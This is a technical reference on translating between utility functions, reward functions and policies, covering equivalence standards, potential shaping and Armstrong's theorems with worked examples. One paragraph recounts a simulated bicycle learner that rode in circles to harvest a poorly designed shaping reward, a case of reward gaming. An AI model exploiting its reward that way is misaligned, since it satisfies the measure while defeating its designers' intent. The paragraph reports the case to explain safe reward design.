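# Converting between utility functions, reward functions and policies

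## What utility functions, reward functions and policies are, and when two descriptions count as the same

A utility function, a reward function and a policy are three ways to describe an agent that makes decisions. A utility function assigns a number to each complete outcome, and the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. A reward function assigns a number at each step, and the agent prefers a higher expected sum of these numbers. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, or a probability for each action, without describing the agent's preferences.

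Different fields describe agents in different ways. Decision theorists use utility functions, as did much early work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, use rewards, and some accept Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that maximising expected cumulative reward can capture every goal. An observer sees only an agent's choices, and economists call the preferences inferred from them revealed preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates that idea to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a policy. A theorem about one description helps people who use another only if there is a way to translate between the two, and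 checking a translation requires a standard for when two descriptions are the same.

### Histories, worlds and policies

An agent gets an observation from its environment, chooses an action, gets another observation, and so on. The sequence so far is the agent's *history*. A *world* is a full description of everything that happens, including what the agent never observes. Each world contains exactly one history, but many worlds can share the same one. For example, the addressee of a letter that never arrives can have the same observations whether it was lost in the post or never written.

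A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action after each possible history. (A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action every time.) Together with the environment, the policy settles how likely each complete history is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write this as a product. For a history $h = o_1, a_1, \dots, o_n, a_n$ of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$,

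$$P(h \mid \pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\;\pi(a_i \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_i),$$

where $e$ stands for the environment's probabilities. The agent controls only half of the factors. So choosing a policy amounts to choosing a *lottery* over histories, meaning a probability distribution over them, but only from the lotteries that this environment makes available.

A utility function $U$ over complete histories then scores a policy by its expected utility:

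$$EU(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,U(h).$$

For a utility function over worlds, the formula is the same, with worlds in place of histories. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has higher expected utility. There is often more than one optimal policy.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody observes a utility directly, so writing one down needs some justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one can start from utilities and derive what an agent should prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the second route in the 1940s, though Frank Ramsey had the main idea in 1926. They found four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries under which the agent ranks lotteries as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function.

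Suppose a traveller can reach a town by ferry, train or bus, and prefers them in that order. In plain words, the four axioms are:

1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the traveller prefers one or is indifferent between them. "I can't compare these" is not an allowed answer.
2. Transitivity. If the traveller likes one lottery at least as much as another, and that one at least as much as a third, then the traveller likes the first at least as much as the third.
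3. Independence. Mixing the same extra option into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, changes nothing. A traveller who prefers the ferry to the train also prefers a coin flip between ferry and bus to a coin flip between train and bus.
4. Continuity. There is a break-even point. For some probability $p$ the traveller is indifferent between the train for certain and a gamble that gives the ferry with probability $p$ and the bus otherwise.

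The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$ exactly when the expected value of $u$ under $L$ is at least its expected value under $M$. The outcomes need not be simple things like train journeys. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, take whole trajectories as the outcomes, and Bowling and colleagues take whole histories, which gives a utility function of the kind in the formula above.

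When there are finitely many outcomes, we can construct the theorem's utility function by giving the worst outcome 0, the best outcome 1, and every other outcome its break-even probability. Suppose the ferry is the traveller's best outcome and the bus the worst. If the traveller is indifferent between the train and a gamble with a 60% chance of the ferry and a 40% chance of the bus, the train gets 0.6. Independence lets us replace each outcome in any lottery with its equivalent gamble between ferry and bus, which reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of getting the ferry. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the traveller prefers the lottery where it is larger.

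The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. The utility function is unique up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means that if $u$ represents the preferences, so does $\alpha u + \beta$ for any $\alpha > 0$ and any $\beta$, and no other function does. Scores of 10, 6 and 0 for ferry, train and bus describe the same traveller as scores of 23, 15 and 3, because in both cases the train is 60% of the way from the bus to the ferry. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 put the three in the same order but describe a different traveller, whose break-even point is 10%.

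A single score therefore carries no information on its own. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences it refers to. For the same reason, there is no automatic way to compare or add the utilities of two agents.

The theorem assumes the axioms, which are open to dispute. Bowling and colleagues point to Robert Aumann's version of utility theory, which drops completeness, and to Ruth Chang's work on values such as justice and mercy that may not be comparable. People's choices in experiments such as the Allais paradox violate independence. An agent that would refuse any chance of a fatal accident, however small, in exchange for a faster journey violates continuity. Agents like these still have policies, but they have no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

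The probability $P(h \mid \pi)$ in the expected-utility formula above can be read as either an objective chance or the agent's degree of belief. Von Neumann and Morgenstern read probabilities as objective chances, but the formalism doesn't require that reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The distinction matters when the agent's beliefs about its environment are wrong.

### States, rewards and returns

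Reinforcement learning usually assumes more structure than a bare history provides. A *state* is a description of the present situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. Given the current state $s$ and the action $a$, the probability of the next state $s'$ does not depend on the earlier history. These probabilities are the *transition dynamics*. A *Markov decision process*, the standard model in the field, consists of states, actions, transition dynamics, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. In this model, a policy can choose actions based on the current state alone.

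The reward function in a Markov decision process has the form $R(s, a, s')$. It is a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest step, though nothing in the general idea of a reward prevents it from depending on the whole history up to that point. The *return* of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later ones scaled down by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Write $r_k$ for the reward at step $k$, counting from 0. A policy's score is its expected return:

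$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid \pi\,\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite when the agent acts forever. If no single reward is larger than 1 in absolute value, no return is larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. When the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, the sum is finite anyway, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

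An agent receives rewards as it goes along. Utility is different in that nobody ever hands any out: it is a way of scoring finished outcomes. The affine freedom from the previous section applies to that finished score and does not carry over automatically to individual rewards. Suppose some histories are longer than others. Adding 1 to the utility of every history leaves all preferences alone, while adding 1 to the reward at every step favours long histories over short ones. (In the infinite discounted case the addition is harmless, because it raises every return by the same $1/(1-\gamma)$.)

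### Four standards of sameness

Numerical closeness is a poor test of whether two objectives agree. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing any preference between policies. They also note that a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Two objectives agree when their numbers imply the same choices, which can mean at least four things.

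Let the traveller make a single choice, and consider five objectives.

| Objective | Ferry | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$ | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| $U_2$ | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| $U_3$ | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| $U_4$ | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| $U_5$ | 23 | 15 | 3 |

Under the weakest standard, two objectives count as the same if they *share at least one optimal policy*. $U_1$ and $U_2$ meet this standard because taking the ferry is optimal under both. But taking the train is also optimal under $U_2$ and scores 6 under $U_1$, so meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that a policy that maximises one objective does well under the other. The relation also isn't transitive, so it can't sort objectives into groups of equivalents. For example, an objective that scores everything equally makes every policy optimal, so it shares an optimal policy with every objective, including $U_1$ and its negative, but those two share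 none with each other.

Requiring *the same set of optimal policies* repairs both problems. $U_1$ and $U_3$ pass: the ferry is the unique best choice under each. This is the standard behind *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), a paper about measuring how similar two reward functions are, and it is a natural one if the agent maximises exactly. (Definitions of "optimal" vary a little here. In their 2024 paper Skalse and Abate reserve the word for policies that take a best action in every state, including states the policy itself never reaches.)

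Still, $U_1$ and $U_3$ rank the options below the ferry differently. If the ferry is out of service, a traveller with $U_1$ takes the train and a traveller with $U_3$ takes the bus. The difference also affects behaviour while the ferry is running if the traveller sometimes errs, for instance by following a softmax policy, which makes better actions more likely but not certain.

A stronger requirement is that two objectives give *the same policy ordering*, a ranking of all policies from best to worst. $U_1$ and $U_4$ both put the ferry above the train and the train above the bus, but their orderings differ once we include policies that randomise. Flipping a coin between ferry and bus is worth 5 under either objective, which is worse than the train under $U_1$, where the train is worth 6, but better than the train under $U_4$, where it is worth 1. $U_5$ orders all policies as $U_1$ does because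 it is twice $U_1$ plus 3.

For Markov rewards there is an exact test. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions give the same policy ordering in a given environment if and only if one can turn the first into the second by some combination of three changes:

- multiplying all rewards by a positive constant;
- *potential shaping*, which adds the discounted potential of the new state and subtracts the potential of the old one, where a potential is any function of the state;
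- moving reward around among an action's possible next states in a way that leaves the action's expected reward unchanged.

If only the set of optimal policies must stay the same, far more changes to the reward function are allowed. The rewards can change in any way that keeps the same actions optimal in each state.

These two standards coincide if we require an added reward $F$ to preserve the optimal policies whatever the original reward was. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), a paper on potential shaping, proves that any such $F$ also preserves the entire policy ordering. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Every policy must then stay optimal under $F$, so all policies have the same expected return under $F$. Adding $F$ to any other reward therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and can't reorder the policies. The change from $U_1$ to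 $U_3$ subtracts 6 from the train's score and adds 6 to the bus's. It keeps the optimum of $U_1$, but it isn't a counterexample, because the same change applied to scores of 5, 6 and 0 moves the optimum from the train to the bus.

By the strongest standard, which comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, two descriptions count as the same when they rank all lotteries over histories the same way. Their theorem implies that two utility functions meet this standard exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other. Descriptions that meet it also rank policies the same way, because every policy produces a lottery over histories. The converse can fail, because there may be lotteries that no policy can produce in a given environment.

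Suppose the ferry is late half the time. One reward function gives 20 for a ferry that arrives on time, 0 for a late one, 6 for the train and 0 for the bus. Another gives 10 for the ferry whether or not it is late, and the same values as the first for the train and bus. Under both, the average reward is 10 for the ferry, 6 for the train and 0 for the bus, so they order all policies identically. Yet an agent with the first reward function strictly prefers a punctual ferry to a late one, while an agent with the second is indifferent. This difference doesn't affect behaviour as long as the ferry is late half the time, whatever the agent does. If the timetable changes and the ferry is always late, the first agent switches to the train and the second stays on the ferry. Skalse and Abate (2024) show more generally that replacing a reward that depends on the next state with its average changes nothing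 under one set of transition dynamics but may change a lot under another.

So the first three standards depend on the environment, but the ranking of lotteries does not. Bowling and colleagues also make goals independent of the environment, by defining a goal as a preference over distributions of histories, regardless of which ones a particular environment allows.

In an environment without chance, it is enough for some purposes that two objectives rank individual histories alike, even if they rank lotteries differently. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) includes a theorem that rewards with the same total order have the same optimal policies when the transition dynamics are deterministic. When outcomes depend on chance, objectives that rank histories alike can have different optimal policies. For example, $U_1$ and $U_4$ rank ferry, train and bus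 in the same order. But if the traveller can choose only between the train and a ticket that leads to the ferry or the bus with equal probability, the train has the higher expected utility under $U_1$ and the ticket has the higher expected utility under $U_4$.

How strict the standard for treating two reward functions as the same should be depends on their use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this by comparing objects computed from a reward function $R$, such as its policy ordering, $f(R)$, and its set of optimal policies, $g(R)$. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then knowing $f(R)$ is enough to work out $g(R)$. The policy ordering therefore determines the optimal policies, but the reverse fails because different orderings can share the same optimal policies.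 Someone who only wants an optimal policy for a known environment can therefore tolerate a reward function that ranks suboptimal policies wrongly.

It is easy to switch between standards of equivalence without noticing. Abel and Ho propose that the meaning of a reward function is a preference ordering over policies and that the numbers are only its form, much as an active and a passive sentence can report the same event. When they then say that potential shaping preserves meaning, they explain "meaning" as optimal behaviour, which is a weaker standard. The switch causes no error there, because potential shaping preserves both. But a change like the one from $U_1$ to $U_3$ preserves optimal behaviour without preserving the ordering.

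### A two-step case

The traveller chooses only once. An agent that acts more than once can also care about how its actions combine, and about the smallest example has two steps and two actions. The agent chooses $a$ or $b$, and then chooses $a$ or $b$ again. It learns nothing from its environment in between, so there are four complete histories: $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$. Its utility is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 otherwise:

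$$U(ab) = U(ba) = 1, \qquad U(aa) = U(bb) = 0.$$

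## Between rewards and utilities over whole histories: adding up and taking differences

In the two-step case, neither action is good or bad on its own, because the utility depends only on whether the second action differs from the first. A reward function must still assign a reward to each step. An obvious choice is to give 0 after the first action and the whole utility after the second. These rewards add up to $U$, so the reward function describes the same agent. But this method doesn't work for an agent that acts forever, because there is no last step at which to give the utility.

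Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Utility versus Reward function*, gave a more general method and worked out which cases it covers. He proved four theorems, two for an agent that acts a fixed number of times and two for an agent that may act forever. In each pair, one theorem covers converting rewards to utilities and the other covers the reverse. Armstrong lets the reward at each step depend on the entire history so far, so his rewards can express more than Markov rewards. His utility functions score worlds, but the arguments are easier to follow when utility depends only on the agent's history.

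Let $h_m$ be the history after $m$ steps, where in each step the agent acts and gets its next observation. The history before the agent acts is $h_0$, and each later history extends the one before it. Let $V_\pi(h_m)$ be the expected utility of an agent that has reached $h_m$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on.

### When the number of steps is fixed

Going from rewards to utilities is the easy direction. Suppose the agent acts $n$ times and gets the reward $R(h_i)$ after step $i$. Let the utility of a complete history be the sum of its rewards:

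$$U(h_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(h_i).$$

Armstrong's first theorem states that an agent that maximises this utility chooses the same policies as an agent that maximises the reward still to come. To see why, stop the agent after $m$ steps and split its expected utility into past and future:

$$V_\pi(h_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(h_i) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\,\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} R(h_i)\;\middle|\;h_m\right].$$

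Nothing the agent does now can change the first sum. The two agents therefore compare policies by the same quantity, apart from a constant.

In the other direction we have a utility function and want rewards. Armstrong fixes a *reference policy*, written $\rho$ here. It doesn't have to be a good policy, and the agent doesn't have to follow it. Its only use is to provide a forecast, $V_\rho(h_m)$, of how things would turn out if the agent followed $\rho$ from now on. The reward at each step is the change in this forecast:

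$$R(h_1) = V_\rho(h_1), \qquad R(h_m) = V_\rho(h_m) - V_\rho(h_{m-1}) \quad \text{for } m \ge 2.$$

The second theorem states that an agent that maximises these rewards chooses the same policies as an agent that maximises $U$. When we add up the rewards after step $m$, every forecast in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. (Sums that collapse like this are called *telescoping* sums.) After the last step there is nothing left to forecast, so $V_\rho(h_n)$ is simply $U(h_n)$, and

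$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} R(h_i) = U(h_n) - V_\rho(h_m).$$

On average, then, an agent that follows $\pi$ from $h_m$ collects $V_\pi(h_m) - V_\rho(h_m)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

Let the reference policy in the two-step case be "always $a$". After a first action of $a$, this policy produces the history $aa$, so the forecast is 0. After $b$, it produces $ba$, so the forecast is 1. The first action therefore earns 0 if it is $a$ and 1 if it is $b$. At the second step, $b$ after $a$ raises the forecast from 0 to 1 and earns 1, while $b$ after $b$ lowers it from 1 to 0 and earns −1. A second action of $a$ follows the reference policy, so it leaves the forecast unchanged and earns 0 in either case.

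| History | First reward | Second reward | Sum | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $aa$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $ab$ | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| $ba$ | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $bb$ | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in the first column depend on the reference policy, so they don't show that $b$ is the better opening. With "always $b$" as the reference policy, the opening $a$ earns 1 and the opening $b$ earns 0. If the reference policy flips a fair coin at each step, both openings earn ½, and the second action then earns +½ if it differs from the first and −½ if it doesn't. All three reward functions add up to the same total on every history. A single reward from this construction measures only how much better or worse the outlook became, supposing that the reference policy $\rho$ takes over.

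An agent that follows $\rho$ expects a reward of 0 at every step after the first, because a correct forecast doesn't change on average. If $\rho$ is an optimal policy, the best available action after the first step has an expected reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative expected reward. An agent with that reward function can therefore act optimally by looking just one step ahead. But building such a reward function requires knowing how well an optimal policy does, which is usually the problem we wanted to solve.

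### Taking differences is potential shaping

The cancelling sums are a case of potential shaping, which reinforcement-learning researchers studied for a practical reason. A learner rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, but these can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

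Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Their answer was potential shaping. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, the added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential is higher near the goal, moving closer earns something and moving away costs something. Over $T$ steps the additions telescope:

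$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

With $\gamma < 1$ and a bounded potential, the first term on the right vanishes as $T$ grows. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, and no policy can influence the state it starts in. So every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, and Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too. Riding in circles no longer pays. (With discounting, the additions around a single loop need not sum to exactly zero, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out. But looping can't raise a policy's total, since the total is the same for every policy.)

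The converse of the theorem also holds. If an added reward $F$ is safe whatever the environment and whatever the original reward, it must have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$. *Calculus on MDPs* gives a simple proof. By the argument in the first section, a safe $F$ gives all policies the same return. For any two infinite paths that start in the same state, there is an environment where the agent can choose between them, so $F$ must give both paths the same return. Let $-\Phi(s)$ be this common return from state $s$. Splitting off the first step of a path gives $-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\,\Phi(s')$, which rearranges to the shaping formula.

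Ng and colleagues assumed that nothing is known about the environment, so that any state might follow any other. That is a lot of ignorance. The designer of a maze usually knows that the agent can't jump from one corner to the opposite one, and one might hope that this knowledge makes other additions safe. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that it often doesn't. The converse still holds if, whenever two different states could follow the current one, some environment compatible with what we know lets the agent choose between them. (In a single known environment far more changes are safe, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show.)

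Armstrong's difference construction fits the shaping formula once we treat each history as a state. The crude reward function gives the whole utility at the last step and 0 at every other step, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Let the potential of an unfinished history be its forecast, $\Phi(h_m) = V_\rho(h_m)$, and let the potential be 0 for the empty history $h_0$ and for every complete history. At a step in the middle, the crude reward is 0 and shaping adds $V_\rho(h_m) - V_\rho(h_{m-1})$. At the last step, the crude reward is $U(h_n)$ and shaping subtracts $V_\rho(h_{n-1})$. These are Armstrong's rewards. In the two-step case with "always $a$", the only nonzero potential is $\Phi(b) = 1$. If an agent opens with $b$, shaping adds 1 to its first reward and subtracts 1 from its second. If it then plays $a$, its utility is 1, so its second reward is 0. If it plays $b$ again, its utility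 is 0, so its second reward is −1.

### Which forecasts have to be right

Armstrong ends his post with a caution. The equivalences need exactly computed values, he writes, so they hold only for agents that are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every consequence of what they believe. In the case of a fixed number of steps, this asks for more than the construction needs. (The checks and corrections of Armstrong's results from here on are this reference's own calculations.)

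The telescoping argument relies only on cancellation, so it doesn't require $V_\rho(h_m)$ to be an expected utility. For example, we can replace the forecasts in the two-step case with arbitrary numbers, say 7 after $a$ and −3 after $b$. The opening $a$ now earns 7, and the second step earns −7 for $aa$ and −6 for $ab$. The opening $b$ earns −3, and the second step earns 4 for $ba$ and 3 for $bb$. The sums for $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$ are still 0, 1, 1 and 0.

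The same thing happens in accounting when a firm values an unfinished building every December and books the change as profit or loss. The valuation can be far off each year, but the errors reverse, and the total profit at the end depends only on what the building sells for. Armstrong notes that his rewards aren't unique, because one can add something at one step and subtract it at a later one, which is what a forecast error does.

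Errors in the utilities of complete histories are different, because no later reward cancels them. If the final value of $aa$ is entered as 2 instead of 0, the rewards for $aa$ sum to 2 and the agent prefers it to every other history. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in ordinary potential shaping. In his example, an agent can end in either of two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1000, the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, and the state before them has potential 0. After shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$. For any discount factor $\gamma$ above 10/99, the agent now picks the first state, even though the second gives the higher original reward.

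The cause is the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which doesn't vanish when the process stops at a finite time, and which the agent can influence by choosing where to end up. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but that doesn't work, because the same difference in potentials can occur one step earlier. Setting the potential to 0 wherever a run ends fixes the problem, and the version of Armstrong's construction above does this.

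Bahrpeyma reviews a theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko (2012) that allows the forecast, or potential, to change at every step while the agent is acting, as long as the number added when the agent enters a state is the number subtracted when it leaves. Suppose the agent breaks this condition by earning 7 for opening with $a$, then revising its forecast for $a$ to 2 and subtracting 2 at the next step. The sums for $aa$ and $ab$ are then 5 and 6, while those for $ba$ and $bb$ are still 1 and 0. The leftover 5 makes $aa$, one of the worst histories, look better than $ba$.

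*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) relies on this tolerance. Its method uses the learner's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, even though that estimate is certainly wrong early in training. The paper includes a proof that the method converges when the learner can store a separate value for every state.

The quality of the forecast still matters for learning. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a standard learning method that keeps a table of estimated values, shaping with $\Phi$ has the same effect as starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of at zero. According to Bahrpeyma, the equivalence needs a rule for choosing actions that ignores a constant added to all of a state's values, such as picking the action with the highest value. A forecast close to the truth gives the learner a head start and a bad one sends it the wrong way for a while, but neither changes what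 the learner is trying to achieve.

Armstrong's caution does apply to the choice of a policy. An agent needs probabilities to compare expected utilities or expected rewards, and mistaken ones can lead it to a bad policy. But as long as its probabilities are coherent, it makes the same choice under $R$ as under $U$, since the rewards along every complete history sum to that history's utility. If its estimates contradict one another, it may choose differently under $R$ than under $U$, even though the two objectives are equivalent.

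### When the agent may act forever

With no last step, the agent needs a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ to keep its returns finite. Armstrong's third theorem handles the direction from rewards to utilities. Let the utility of an infinite history $h$ be its return:

$$U(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1} R(h_i)$$

When the rewards are bounded, the sum converges and the utility is bounded too. After $m$ steps, the agent's expected utility is the discounted sum of past rewards plus $\gamma^m$ times the expected return from then on. The past rewards are fixed and $\gamma^m$ is positive, so the expected utility is a positive affine transformation of the expected return, and both give the same ranking of policies. Every bounded reward function with a discount factor therefore has a matching bounded utility function.

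The way back runs into two obstacles. The first is the discount itself. The agent counts a reward at step $m$ at only $\gamma^{m-1}$ of its face value, while a utility function over histories does no such thing. Armstrong compensates by inflating later rewards:

$$R(h_m) = \gamma^{-m}\big(V_\rho(h_m) - V_\rho(h_{m-1})\big) \quad \text{for } m \ge 2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this multiplies the change in the forecast by about 2.9 at the tenth step and by about 38,000 at the hundredth.

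The second obstacle is that the forecast never becomes a fact. With $n$ steps, $V_\rho(h_n)$ is the utility itself, whatever $\rho$ is. In an infinite history there is always more to come, and $V_\rho$ keeps assuming that $\rho$ will take over. Armstrong therefore requires that the choice of policy eventually stops mattering. He writes that $U$ *asymptotically ignores the future* if there is a function $f$ with $f(m) \to 0$ such that

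$$|V_\pi(h_m) - V_{\pi'}(h_m)| < f(m)$$

for every history $h_m$ of length $m$ and all policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. After enough steps, nothing the agent can still do changes its expected utility by much.

The fourth theorem states that the construction works under this condition. Stop the agent at $h_m$ and let it follow $\pi$ until step $n$. The discounted rewards in between telescope to

$$\gamma^{-(m+1)}\big(V_\rho(h_n) - V_\rho(h_m)\big).$$

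By the condition, replacing $V_\rho(h_n)$ with $V_\pi(h_n)$ introduces an error smaller than $f(n)$ inside the brackets. The average of $V_\pi(h_n)$ over the ways the run can go is $V_\pi(h_m)$. The error goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the expected return is $\gamma^{-(m+1)}\big(V_\pi(h_m) - V_\rho(h_m)\big)$. This is a positive affine transformation of the expected utility, with constants that don't depend on $\pi$.

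There is a slip in how the construction begins. Armstrong sets the first reward to $V_\rho(h_1)$, as he did for a fixed number of steps, without the factor $\gamma^{-1}$ that the pattern calls for. His proof covers every history with at least one step in it, where the first reward is already in the past. At the very first choice, though, the return of a complete history is

$$\gamma^{-1}\,U(h) - (\gamma^{-1} - 1)\,V_\rho(h_1),$$

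and the second term depends on the first action. The agent is slightly biased against openings that the reference policy would follow up well.

A small change to the two-step case shows that this can matter. Let $U(ba) = 1.5$ and keep the other utilities the same, so that $ba$ is the unique best history. Suppose the agent acts forever but nothing after the second action affects its utility. With $\gamma = ½$ and "always $a$" as the reference policy, the uncorrected first rewards are 0 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$. At the second step, the reward is 4 for $b$ after $a$, −6 for $b$ after $b$, and 0 for $a$ after either action. Discounting the second reward by half gives a return of 2 for $ab$ and 1.5 for $ba$, so the agent picks the wrong history. If we multiply the first reward by $\gamma^{-1} = 2$, the return of $ba$ becomes 3, and all four returns are exactly twice the utilities. With this easy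 correction, the theorem holds at every history.

The infinite construction is also potential shaping. Set $\Phi(h_0) = 0$ and $\Phi(h_m) = \gamma^{-(m+1)}\,V_\rho(h_m)$ for $m \ge 1$. Then $\gamma\,\Phi(h_m) - \Phi(h_{m-1})$ equals Armstrong's reward, with the corrected first step. An infinite history has no last step at which to give the crude reward, so the shaping is added to a reward of zero. By the theorem of Ng and colleagues, the agent ought to be indifferent between all policies.

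It doesn't, because this potential is not bounded in general. The leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(h_T)$ equals $\gamma^{-1}V_\rho(h_T)$, which tends to $\gamma^{-1}U(h)$. The shaping theorem requires this term to vanish, but here it contains all of the agent's preferences. An appendix to *Calculus on MDPs* gives a similar warning, using a walker on the integers who starts at 0 and must move one further from 0 at each step. The paths to the left and right never meet again, so any reward function on them is the shaping term of some potential, possibly an unbounded one. Histories also never rejoin after they branch, so every reward function over histories has the form of potential shaping. Only the boundedness of the potential separates the harmless reward functions from those that can express any preference at all.

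### How large the rewards have to be

Even when the fourth theorem applies, a bounded utility function can give unbounded rewards. In Armstrong's example, playing $a$ at step $i$ adds $\beta^i$ to the agent's utility, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so later plays add less. With "always $b$" as the reference policy, the forecast counts only the $a$'s already played, so playing $a$ at step $m$ earns a reward of $(\beta/\gamma)^m$. Armstrong writes that these rewards grow without limit if $\beta < \gamma$, but the inequality should be reversed. The rewards shrink when $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, whereas $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ give a reward of $1.8^m$, which exceeds 300 at step 10.

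His other example works for any discount factor $\gamma < 1$. Playing $a$ at step $i$ adds $1/i^2$ to the utility. The total never exceeds about 1.64, but the reward for $a$ at step $m$ is $\gamma^{-m}/m^2$, which grows without bound as $m$ increases. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is 0.03 at step 10, 3.8 at step 100 and about 35,000 at step 200.

A bounded reward function with discount factor $\gamma$ can give every history a return equal to its utility if and only if there is a constant $C$ such that any two histories that agree for the first $n$ steps have utilities within $C\gamma^n$ of each other.

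To prove the test, first suppose that no reward exceeds $l$ in absolute value. Two histories that agree for $n$ steps get the same rewards up to then, so their returns differ by at most $2l\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. For the converse, choose one infinite continuation of every unfinished history, and let the forecast at $h_n$ be the utility of that continuation. Successive forecasts then differ by at most $C\gamma^{n-1}$, so dividing their differences by $\gamma^{n-1}$ gives bounded rewards. The forecasts converge to the utility along every history, so these rewards give the right returns.

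So discounting limits how much an agent can care about the distant future, and this fixed limit shrinks exponentially. Armstrong's first example meets the test exactly when $\beta \le \gamma$. The second fails it for every choice of reference policy, because the steps after $n$ can contribute roughly $1/n$ to the utility, which shrinks more slowly than any $\gamma^n$.

If only the optimal policy must be preserved, as under the weaker standards from the first section, the problem disappears in both examples. A reward of 1 for every $a$ makes "always $a$" optimal, as it is under both utility functions. But an agent with this reward function makes different trade-offs between the near and distant future, and the difference will show as soon as it faces a choice where it can't have every $a$.

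### Utilities that depend on the infinite tail

To show why his condition on the future is needed, Armstrong considers a utility function that is 1 if the agent always plays $a$ and 0 if it ever plays $b$. If the reference policy $\rho$ is "always $b$", the forecast is 0 after every history, because $\rho$ will play $b$ next. The forecast never changes, so all rewards are 0. An agent with these rewards is indifferent between all policies, although always playing $a$ would give it a utility of 1.

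In a ten-step version, the utility is 1 if all ten actions are $a$. The forecast under "always $b$" stays at 0 until the tenth $a$ in a row, which earns a reward of 1. With a hundred steps, the hundredth $a$ earns it. The construction works for any finite number of steps, but the reward comes at the last step. With infinitely many steps there is no last step, so the reward never comes.

Armstrong claims only that his method can't turn this utility function into a reward function with such a reference policy. With "always $a$" as the reference policy, the method succeeds. The forecast is 1 as long as the agent has played only $a$, and drops to 0 at the first $b$. If we also subtract the initial forecast of 1 at the first step, which shifts all returns equally, then playing $a$ always earns 0 and the first $b$, at step $m$, earns $-\gamma^{-m}$. Discounted back to the start, this is a loss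 of $1/\gamma$ for every $m$. So "always $a$" has a return of 0, every history with a $b$ in it has a return of $-1/\gamma$, and the reward function ranks histories and lotteries just as the utility function does.

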